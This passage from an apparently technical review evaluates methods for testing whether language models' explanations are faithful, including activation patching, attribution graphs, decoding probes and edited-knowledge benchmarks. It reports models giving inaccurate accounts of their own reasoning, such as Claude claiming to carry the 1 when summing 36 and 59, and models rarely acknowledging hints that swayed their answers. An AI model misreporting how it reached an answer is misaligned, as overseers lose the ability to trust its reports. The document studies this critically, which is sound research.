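Some of the similarity between the two matrices also comes from the method itself. Just before the first layer, the clean and corrupted inputs differ only at the edited words, so restoring an edited word there completely undoes its part of the edit, whatever the model writes afterwards. If the edit affects both outputs, both matrices will therefore tend to have large values at the edited words in the early layers. Researchers could use a baseline to measure how much this contributes to a score, for instance by pairing each answer with an explanation they know to be false. Yeo and colleagues report no such baseline.

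### The case against hidden tokens and noise

Yeo and colleagues chose patching over SHAP, the Shapley-value method behind CC-SHAP, because SHAP hides tokens, which makes the inputs out-of-distribution. They tested the two methods on ComVE with one small chat model, Gemma-2-2B-chat. They gave the model the nonsensical and sensible sentences separately and kept only the items it classified correctly both times. They counted how often each method gave a higher average score to the words that differ between the two sentences than to the words the sentences share. SHAP did so in 12% of cases with the sensible sentence, while patching did so in nearly 95% of cases across both sentences.

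This gap is large, but part of it follows from how the methods work. Patching starts from two sentences that differ only in those words, so no other word can have an effect before the first layer. SHAP compares each word with its absence. In "Monkeys have long necks", hiding "Monkeys" could matter as much as hiding "long", so a high score for "Monkeys" wouldn't be a mistake. Yeo and colleagues accept that the changed words needn't always score highest. They argue that a method that scores certain words as important in the original sentence should also score them as important when changing them reverses the answer. That is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that unusual inputs caused SHAP to fail.

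The evidence against using noise is better. Some earlier patching work added random noise to the vectors for the input's key words. On ComVE, this left the model giving the two possible answers about equal probability, as it might if the question were unintelligible. Replacing the key words made the model switch answers, as a counterfactual input should.

Zhang and Nanda studied how noise affects GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the *attention heads* involved, the units within a layer that move information between positions. Three of them copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, and normally give that name an average of 0.58 of their attention. If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", these heads work the same way but copy "John"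 instead. When noise is added instead, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda also restored the heads that guide these three, which recovered all of the lost performance after a name replacement but only about half of it after noise.

So replacing words is better, provided the result is still normal text. CaF's edits don't always produce normal text. One example in the appendix replaces "parents" with "action", perhaps because a replacement must have exactly as many tokens as the original.

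### What the scores follow

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, a family of models from 2024, each in a base version and a chat version. They used 100 examples from each of the three datasets and averaged over three repetitions. These are the ComVE results, with every score except accuracy multiplied by 100:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | CC-SHAP | CaF | CaF(T) | CaF(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
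| 2B base | 52 | 82 | −6 | −6 | 5 |
| 2B chat | 69 | 98 | 44 | 54 | 43 |
| 9B base | 68 | 47 | 24 | 33 | 17 |
| 9B chat | 91 | 91 | 40 | 53 | 35 |
| 27B base | 86 | 82 | 39 | 51 | 23 |
| 27B chat | 95 | 76 | 51 | 61 | 46 |

The two measures often disagree. The smallest base model's explanations look highly faithful by CC-SHAP and entirely unrelated to its answers by CaF. Across the six models, the published scores for the two measures correlate at about 0 on CoS-E and 0.2 on each of the other datasets. The CC-SHAP scores are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They range from 0.15 to 0.98 here, while Parcalabescu and Frank's own scores for post-hoc explanations never exceeded 0.26. Their models were different, but that is a large gap for a measure that is supposed to be stable.

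CaF was higher for the chat version than for the base version in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat training makes explanations more faithful. CC-SHAP was higher for the chat version in only five of the nine, and in none of the three at the largest model size. The prompts also differed, with three worked examples for the base models and none for the chat models.

CaF correlates most strongly with accuracy. Across the six models, the correlation is about 0.96 on CoS-E, 0.98 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on ComVE. Yeo and colleagues mention a positive relationship between performance and faithfulness but don't report these correlations, which can be calculated from their table. Six related models is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a low score may reflect poor task performance rather than an unfaithful explanation. A model that can't do the task may hardly change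 its answer when the key words change, so its answer matrix contains only small, fairly random numbers. Cosine similarity ignores their size, so this random pattern counts as much as a strong one would, and it is unlikely to match the explanation's pattern. The 2B base model got 52% on a task with two possible answers, about what guessing would give. Its score of −6 may mean only that its answers had no clear cause to compare with the explanations.

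Yeo and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how plausible the explanations were, and found that models with more plausible explanations had higher CaF scores. They advise caution because the sample is small. Skill at the task could also explain this result, since a more capable model writes more convincing explanations and, for the reason just given, gets higher CaF scores.

### A false explanation with a high score

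The main problem with CaF is that the calculation doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true.

In one e-SNLI example in the appendix, the premise says the curtains are blue and the hypothesis mentions red curtains. Gemma-2-2B-chat's answer depended on "blue" and "red curtains", as it should. But the model's explanation falsely states that the sentence does not mention the curtains' colour. The explanation still has a CaF score of 0.74, far above the model's average of 0.11 on this dataset.

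The score is high because the same words affected both outputs at similar layers. A false statement about the colour can depend on the word "blue" as much as a true one. The matrices record only how far the probabilities moved, so they can't distinguish "the curtains are blue" from "the sentence doesn't mention a colour". A reader can tell from the premise that this explanation is wrong, but most of the explanations that worry people are harder to check.

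A plausible explanation could pass in the same way. Suppose the model in the bamboo example relies on the word "not" but explains that selling means taking money. Changing "not" to "now" changes the answer. It also makes the explanation much less likely as a reason for "contradiction", because the hypothesis then agrees with the premise. The word "not" could therefore dominate both matrices, and the explanation could score high even though it leaves out the real reason.

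So CaF, like CC-SHAP, measures self-consistency. It compares the internal causes of two outputs, whereas a surface test compares the outputs themselves. Yeo and colleagues describe CaF as a closer test of true faithfulness. It does measure something closer to the model's computation, but it is no closer to checking the explanation's claims, which requires a method that analyzes the explanation's content.

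A high score could still be useful, because if the explanation depends on the same activations as the answer, the model at least had access to the right information when it wrote the explanation. Even this weaker conclusion needs a control, as *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows with other internal measures. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence before each question saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the share of answers choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations gave the expert's view as the reason.

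Eftekharizadeh then examined the models' activations for signs that the explanation had used the hint anyway. In the most promising case, a pattern in the activations predicted very accurately which option the expert had named, and changing the activations along that pattern had a clear effect. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, the new pattern, which was unrelated to the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. None of the positive results in the three main models passed a control of this kind. The fourth model passed on one measure, although the real and control interventions changed the activations by unequal amounts.

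The experiments failed to establish that the explanations used the hint, as Eftekharizadeh says, but they didn't rule it out. CaF wasn't among the measures tested, but its scores are open to the same doubt, because two outputs can depend on the same activations for reasons unrelated to the one the model gives.

### Costs and pitfalls of patching

CaF needs one patched run for every combination of token and layer, so 30 tokens in a model with 40 layers take 1,200 runs. Yeo and colleagues expect CaF to need less compute than CC-SHAP for small models because CC-SHAP's compute grows with the number of tokens, but CaF's does too, and they give no timings. Like unlearning, CaF needs access to the model's internals. A replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original, so an edit that works for one model may not work for another that splits text differently. CaF can't detect anything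 important before the edited words, so Yeo and colleagues favoured examples where the key words come early.

The choice of words to edit also affects what patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", most of their methods missed two of the three heads that copy the name, but almost every method found all three when they changed the first two names instead. Another edit to the same example could therefore give a different CaF score for the answer and explanation.

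CaF measures effects in probabilities, which Zhang and Nanda also advise against. Some parts of a model make the correct answer less likely, so restoring one of them should lower that answer's probability. But if the edit has already reduced the probability to 0.03, it can't fall by more than 0.03, and the effect is easy to miss. They recommend the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a specific wrong one. That works well for "Mary" against "John", but an explanation of thirty words has no single wrong alternative to compare it with.

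Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. It might seem that removing a component and restoring it should give the same result, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that they measure different things. Let $Y(s, m)$ be the output when the component has its activation from input $m$ and the rest of the model runs on input $s$. With $c$ for the clean input and $k$ for the corrupted one,

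$$\text{restoring} = Y(k,c) - Y(k,k), \qquad \text{removing} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,k).$$

The gap between the two is an *interaction*, meaning that the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, while removing either one loses it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer and removing one leaves it intact.

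Both situations occur in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. Restoring one of the copying heads raises the logit difference by 2.58, but removing that head lowers the difference by only 0.29. Nine other heads help the model detect that a name has appeared twice. All nine are in the top 26 of 144 heads when ranked by the effect of removing them, but only one is when ranked by the effect of restoring them. CaF restores activations, so it should be fairly good at finding causes that could each produce the answer alone, but it may miss causes that only work together.

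The two patching directions agree much better when the clean and corrupted texts are similar. Changing a noun from singular to plural gave a correlation of 0.996 between the two rankings of heads. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones gave 0.51, and only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. CaF's edits are usually short, which favors agreement, but these correlations are for single heads and may not carry over to CaF, which restores everything at one position and layer.

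Backup pathways cause problems mainly for methods that remove parts of a model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers disable an attention head, other parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, across model sizes and families. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example where removing a backup head causes a drop of only 0.05 while the main copying heads are working, but 0.31 once they are gone.

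The effects of single patches don't add up to the effect of patching a group either. Removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, while removing only the 26 heads known to perform the task lowers it by 4.75. Without those 26 heads, the others push the model towards the wrong name. Yeo and colleagues partly checked for this problem by restoring ten layers at a time, which never changed a CaF score by more than 0.04. They didn't try restoring several words together, although an answer in natural language inference usually depends on a combination of words.

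Patched activations can be out-of-distribution too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how copying only part of an activation can cause this. For example, if each activation has two numbers and the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Copying the first number of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. This may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a route through the model that ordinary inputs never use.

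CaF copies whole activations, so each one is natural by itself, but the combination may not be, because the activation for "selling" ends up among others that the model computed from a text about donating. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether interventions like this produce the expected answer only because some later part of the model is active outside its normal range. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and simple grammar tasks, and found no such cases among successful patches of whole activations.

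To see how much their check could miss, they built hidden routes into the models. The check caught 80% to 94% of the cases where a hidden route pushed individual units outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% of the cases where every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

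## Checking what an explanation says against the mechanism inside

CaF gave a high score to a false explanation about curtains because the calculation doesn't take the explanation's meaning into account. To check a claim such as "I added the ones and carried the 1", researchers have to work out at least part of how the model reached its answer, then compare that with the explanation.

The best-known attempt concerns this claim. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a range of prompts, including 36 + 59, the example Barez and colleagues use.

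### Building an attribution graph

A model's layers contain many small units called neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore use a more readable substitute model to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output:

1. They train a substitute for the parts of each layer that transform each position's vector separately. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls it a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million *features*, few of which are active at once, and it learns to reproduce what the neurons compute. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
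2. They run one prompt. Wherever the substitute differs from the real model, they add an "error node" to make up the difference. They copy the attention patterns from the real model and hold them fixed.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The features become the graph's nodes, and the effects become its links.
4. They drop the nodes and links that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
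5. They go back to the real model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the real model, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, these experiments would largely have supported that explanation.

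### What Claude did with 36 + 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, two groups of features work in parallel. One group computes a rough total: features for "add something near 36 to something near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, using what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature. This feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to "the sum ends in 5". Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so combining the two results gives the right answer without a carry.

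When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They drew a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to the carrying.

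Lindsey and colleagues tested the lookup feature on a prompt that doesn't look like arithmetic. The model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995, and the same feature for 6 and 9 was active. Suppressing this feature changed the model's prediction. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected under the lookup account, because 9 plus 9 is 18.

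This is good evidence that the real model uses the lookup feature. It is weaker evidence that the model never carries a 1, because a carrying step could be hidden in an error node or in the attention patterns. But the steps in the graph are enough to produce 95 without carrying, so the explanation is probably wrong about the carrying step.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process. That is plausible, but the graph traces only the answer "95", so it doesn't show where the sentence about carrying came from.

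The method has major limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graph also doesn't explain why attention moved information where it did. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", an important link between the "antonym" and "large" features seems to work by changing attention, so the graph doesn't show it.

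The interventions also need care. To limit side effects, the researchers hold features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer match the graph's direct links. Because that agreement is guaranteed, it isn't evidence that the graph is right, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. Some edits also had to be unnaturally strong. For example, to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, they set the synonym features to six times their usual activation.

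Attribution graphs can therefore show that a particular explanation is wrong, but a hand-picked set of successes can't show how often explanations are wrong.

### Reading the missing step

A check that takes less work looks for just one step of the reasoning, so it can cover many questions. *NeuroFaith* applies it to questions that take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. To answer by reasoning, a model has to get from *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. Bergman appears in neither the question nor the answer, so he is convenient to look for in the model's computation between the two.

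The model answers the question and then explains its answer. Another model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the intermediate name from the explanation. The researchers then take activations from the last token of "Persona" at several layers and decode them with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the model describe it in words. The explanation counts as faithful if the extracted name appears in at least one of these descriptions.

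In one example, a model answers correctly and names the linguist Morris Halle in its explanation, but the name decoded from its activations is Noam Chomsky. A surface test would probably miss this mismatch, because the answer is right and the explanation is reasonable.

The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions drawn from Wikidata. The last three columns cover only the questions that the model answered correctly:

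| Model | Correct answers | Explanation gives the right name | Right name decoded | Explanation's name decoded ("faithful") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

All four models gave the right name in their explanations more often than the researchers could decode it from their activations, including when their answers were wrong. *NeuroFaith* interprets the difference as models finding the right name internally but failing to mention it. That may happen in some cases, but on average the reverse was more common, with models naming the director in their explanations although the researchers found no sign of his name at the point where the model should have needed it.

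There are at least three possible reasons. The model may have gone straight from the film to the country and worked out the director afterwards, in which case the explanation is unfaithful. It may have identified the director at a position the researchers didn't examine. Or Patchscopes may have failed to decode a name that was there. We can't tell from the figures which of these happened, so the last column isn't a very good estimate of how many explanations are faithful.

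A positive result is also uncertain, because a model might recall Bergman whenever the prompt mentions *Persona* yet still go directly from the film to Sweden. On these questions the researchers read the activations without changing them, so they can show that the name was present but not that the model used it.

They also calculated a direction from the difference between explanations that had passed and failed, and added it to the activations to try to make explanations more faithful. This turned 9% to 11% of the Gemma models' unfaithful explanations into faithful ones. Subtracting a direction that earlier work had linked to hallucination did the same for 9% to 10%, so some of the improvement may come from models getting more facts right.

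*NeuroFaith* does intervene in a version for classifying news articles and legal documents. For each concept, such as "business", the researchers average the activations of texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. They remove increasing amounts of the resulting direction and fit a line to the probability of the model's answer. A concept mentioned in the explanation counts as important if the slope is statistically distinguishable from zero and has the right sign. (As printed, the formula counts a concept when removing it makes the answer *more* likely, which is presumably a slip.)

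For correctly classified news articles, 55% of the concepts in Gemma 2 2B's explanations passed, compared with 96% for the 9B model and 74% for the 27B model. These figures come closer to measuring faithfulness because they depend on what happens when the concept is removed. However, the test compares each slope with zero, not with the effect of removing an irrelevant direction, which might also have changed the probability.

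### Present but not used

A model can represent a concept clearly without using it for the task at hand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of recent Claude models, demonstrates this. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate a direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They can then see which words' directions are strong in a given activation and swap one word's direction for another's.

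Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never names its language. The model's internal direction for "Spanish" was strong whatever the task. They then replaced it with the direction for "French". The model now identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language could be decoded about equally often in every task, but the replacement mainly affected tasks that required the model to report the language or reason from it.

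The same technique can show that a model does use an intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate step "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *NeuroFaith*'s two-step experiment lacks this kind of evidence.

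Eftekharizadeh describes two other papers from September 2026 that report similar gaps between what researchers can decode from a model and what drives it. Sudheendra and Srivastava could decode almost perfectly whether an argument was logically valid, even where the model did little better than chance at judging validity. Editing the activations along the decoded direction had weak effects that weren't clearly different from those of random directions. Tiwari and colleagues found that what a truthfulness detector reads from a model can differ from what drives the model's behaviour.

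In Eftekharizadeh's own experiments, the expert hint changed the answer on 64% of questions for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but on only 30% for one with 1 billion. Eftekharizadeh was equally able to decode from both models which option the expert had named.

### What a model can put into words

The study of Claude models also suggests why an explanation might leave out what the model did. The researchers split each concept's representation into the part along the word directions and the rest. The first part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet when they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. A swap of the same size in the rest of the representation had this effect 5% of the time. So a model can represent much that has little direct influence on what it reports.

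A model can use a quantity but represent it in a reportable form only when a task calls for it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no number was prominent among the word directions, and swapping the number directions had no effect. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers became prominent, and swapping them changed the answer.

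This could explain the reply about carrying the 1. A model might add numbers using features that hardly affect its reports, then answer "how did you get that?" by describing the method it has read about most often. But this is an inference, because the experiments used later models and didn't examine that explanation. The arithmetic results are also mixed. Swapping number words often failed to change answers, and one explanation the researchers consider is that models work with small integers outside the reportable part. But when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in reportable form, in that order. A model might report those numbers accurately and still be wrong about how it added 4 and 17.

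### A stricter standard of evidence

Eftekharizadeh proposes a general rule for claims that an explanation draws on what caused the answer. Researchers should repeat the experiment with a control that resembles the original as closely as possible but carries no information about the supposed cause. Only the effect beyond the control counts. The paper applies this to three common kinds of evidence:

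- A few components of the model account for most of an effect. They might matter for any fluent text, so the control is a set of components from the same layers that are equally important in general.
- Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation. Almost any foreign activation might do this, so the control is one from a run in which the expert named a different option.
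- Researchers can decode the cause, and editing the activations along the decoded direction has an effect. The control is a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels.

The control for copied activations is the most convincing. Activations from the run with the original hint moved Eftekharizadeh's measure of the explanation by 0.194, and activations from a run where the hint named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore occurred whichever option the expert had named, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the explanation uses the hint.

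For decoded directions, the paper sets numerical thresholds. Let $\theta$ be the effect of an edit along the decoded direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of the control edit, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the option in the hint. The share of the effect that the control reproduces is

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}.$$

A result passes if the 95% interval for $\theta$ excludes zero, the interval for $R$ lies entirely below 0.5, and the interval for $\theta_0$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Passing is necessary to establish that the model used the cause, but it isn't sufficient, since the real edit might be larger than the control edit. A failure means only "not established", because the model could have used the cause in a way the experiment didn't test.

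The general rule and the asymmetry between passing and failing seem right, but the thresholds are less convincing. The largest effect of the decoded direction in the study was 0.0028, so a control's effect could be 30 times as large and still fall within the limit of 0.1. Every test in the study met that condition, so it never helped separate good evidence from bad.

A more serious problem is that the scrambled control may carry information about which option the expert named, although Eftekharizadeh describes it as carrying none. The procedure takes the real differences between activations under one hint and under another and scrambles only their labels, so the control direction is a mixture of real differences between hints. Removing that direction may therefore also remove some information about the expert's choice, which would help explain why doing so reproduced most of the effect in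 one model. The decoded direction's failure to beat this control shows that it wasn't specific to a particular pair of options, but not that the effect was unrelated to the hint.

The edits were also unlikely to reveal much. Each one changed a single direction at one position, the end of the question. The sentence about the expert stayed in the prompt, so the model could still get the expert's choice from it when writing the explanation. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that edits at a single position can miss pathways that involve several positions. In addition, the answer stays the same when the hint changes, so the expert goes from agreeing with the answer to disagreeing with it. An effect could therefore reflect the disagreement rather than the particular option the expert chose.

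Like CaF, the standard also concerns whether an explanation depends on the cause, not whether it is true.

Lindsey and colleagues didn't use scrambled controls for the addition feature, but their result has some of the same strength because their account predicted a specific new output. Many disturbances could have stopped the model from answering 1995, but far fewer would have made it answer 1998. The same reasoning applies where the model's answer changed to Sacramento, and where it changed to six, the number of legs on an ant.

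### Training a model on the results of interventions

Once researchers have intervened on a model, they can train it to describe what happened. Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for passing a surface test. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead used the results of three kinds of experiment as the correct answers to questions about a model:

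- What kind of text activates this internal feature?
- If an activation from another sentence replaces the one here, does the output change, and to what? The sentences were facts such as "Paris is the capital of", paired with a version about Rome.
- If the hint is removed from this question, does the answer change, and to what? The hints were lines such as "Hint: A" after a multiple-choice question.

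They leave the original model as it is and train a copy, or a different model, to answer these questions about it. The copy's explanations are therefore not quite self-explanations. For the two kinds of question about interventions, these are the shares of replies that were exactly right about Qwen3-8B:

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
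| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without additional training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it would change in about half. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models rarely acknowledge hints. A fairly ordinary kind of training corrected much of this failure.

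Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings, because a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. But the hint result has a simpler reading. A trained copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint largely by answering the question itself, which doesn't require any access to what happened inside the original model.

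For internal features, the advantage seems to depend on how similar the explaining model is to the model it explains. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, but improved when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Eftekharizadeh also cites work by Singh and colleagues (2026) in which earlier evidence of introspection failed when compared with predictions made from the input alone. Llama's 54% in the table is a similar reason for caution, since Llama had no special access to Qwen and still got more than half of the replies exactly right.

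The trained explanations generalized to new cases of the same kind, and the feature descriptions generalized furthest. Li and colleagues trained models on individual features, then tested them on held-out features, whole activations from ordinary text, and differences between two activations. They scored each description by having another model use it to predict where the activity would occur, then correlating the prediction with the real activity. For whole activations, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions scored about 0.50, compared with 0.39 for copying the description of the most similar training feature. For differences, the scores were 0.32 and 0.19. Training on under 1% of the features was enough to reach most of this performance.

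Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so the results don't show that learning to describe features helps a model predict the effect of a hint. The explainers can also learn mistakes from the interpretability methods that supplied their training answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that in high-stakes cases people should check such explanations with more rigorous methods, including experiments on the model.

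The questions about interventions also specify what to change, but a person who asks a model how it added 36 and 59 usually doesn't know which feature to ask about.

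## Testing the tests on models with edited knowledge

When faithfulness tests disagree, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such explanations by editing the knowledge stored in a model.

Researchers edit one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy so that it treats London as the capital. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the Berlin model and unfaithful for the London model. A working test should give that explanation a higher score on the Berlin model than "No, because London is the capital of France". Both explanations are false and almost identical in wording, so a test can't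 separate them by how convincing a person would find them.

### Diagnosticity

The share of such pairs that a test gets right is its *diagnosticity*. Chan, Kong and Liang introduced the idea in a 2022 study that tested measures of attribution, using random numbers as the unfaithful attributions. Random words wouldn't work as an unfaithful explanation in ordinary language, because they wouldn't explain anything.

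Let $Z$ be a set of pairs, each with a faithful explanation $u$ and an unfaithful one $v$, and let $F$ be the score that a test gives. Then

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\Bigl[\mathbb{1}\bigl(F(u)>F(v)\bigr)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\bigl(F(u)=F(v)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a test prefers the faithful explanation in six of ten pairs, prefers the unfaithful one in two and ties on two, its diagnosticity is $(6 + 1)/10 = 0.7$. A test that guesses at random gets about 0.5.

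### Four tasks and two ways to edit

The benchmark has four tasks, and in each one the edits should change the reason for the answer but not the answer itself:

- *Fact-checking* asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" One model has the "fact" that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer.
- *Analogy* asks for the missing word in "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One model has the real capitals. In the other, one of the two countries has a new capital, so the model has to rely on Athens and Paris being cities in their countries.
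- *Object counting* asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two for a model that classes countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
- *Multi-hop reasoning* uses 200 questions from StrategyQA that need several facts. One asks whether the original James Bond actor was born near the Washington Monument. The answer is "no" whether the model has Sean Connery being born in India or in Germany.

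Zaman and Srivastava edit the models in two ways. *In-context editing* (ICE) puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. *MEMIT* changes the weights in layers that store facts. It requires each fact to be written as a subject, a relation and an object, so they didn't use it for the multi-hop questions.

The main experiments use ICE on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Zaman and Srivastava generated explanations that state the edited fact instead of using the models' own, because those might not mention it.

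They scored the four ways of damaging a chain of thought, CC-SHAP (which compares how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation), and simulatability (how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer). The word-insertion test doesn't fit this design because it checks whether the model's new explanation mentions the inserted word. Here the explanations are fixed in advance, so neither one in a pair would mention it.

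### Which test did best

Zaman and Srivastava found that filler tokens, the test that replaces the chain of thought with dots, did best overall. It scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.89 for Gemma on fact-checking, and 0.68 for Qwen and 0.59 for Gemma on the multi-hop questions. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 0.07, so 0.59 is only just above chance. CC-SHAP ranged from 0.32 to 0.94 depending on the task and model.

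Replacing the reasoning with dots is about as crude as a surface test can be, yet it did better than a measure that calculates how the model used each part of its input. This does not fit the expectation that measures improve as they get closer to the model's internals.

Scores that vary continuously also did better in general than yes-or-no scores. Lanham and colleagues' tests originally recorded how often the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava instead measure how far its probability falls:

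$$F = p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}.$$

For paraphrasing, where a change is a bad sign, they use $1 - (p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}})$.

A yes-or-no test gives both explanations in a pair the same score unless the answer changes for only one of them. Suppose it ties on 95 of 100 pairs and is right about the other five. Its diagnosticity is 0.525, barely better than guessing, even though it never made a mistake. Simulatability scored between 0.50 and 0.51 in all the follow-up experiments, probably because it nearly always tied. A continuous test that scores 0.5 has usually got about half the pairs wrong.

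When scores are continuous, diagnosticity ignores the size of a difference, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. Gemma's probabilities barely changed when Zaman and Srivastava cut its explanations short or replaced them with dots. They warn that continuous scores can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

### What the dots measure

The winning score turns out to measure something very simple. Let $p(u)$ and $p(v)$ be the probabilities of the answer after the model reads the faithful and the unfaithful explanation, and let $p(\text{dots})$ be its probability after the dots. If the model gives the same answer after both explanations, then

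$$F(u) - F(v) = \bigl[p(u) - p(\text{dots})\bigr] - \bigl[p(v) - p(\text{dots})\bigr] = p(u) - p(v).$$

The dots cancel out, and the cancellation is exact if the two explanations produce the same number of dots, as "Berlin" and "London" do. The test therefore gives the better score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer.

A variation in the appendix fits this account. The standard test replaces every character with three dots, so a longer explanation gives a longer row of dots. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole explanation with a single set of three dots, its length no longer mattered, and scores rose on every task for both models, to 0.95 and 0.93 on fact-checking and 0.74 and 0.77 on the multi-hop questions. Using stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks instead of dots made almost no difference.

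The faithful explanation unsurprisingly makes the model more confident here. The prompt has just stated that Berlin is the capital of France, so an explanation that repeats this agrees with the prompt, while one that names London contradicts it. A high score shows that the model is sensitive to that agreement, but it doesn't necessarily show that the test can recognize the model's reasoning.

The difference would matter in the bamboo example. The explanation about selling would probably raise the probability of "contradiction" more than the explanation about the negation, even if the model had relied on the word "not". The filler test would then score the plausible explanation higher than the faithful one. The benchmark can't detect this failure because it makes the two explanations in each pair about equally plausible.

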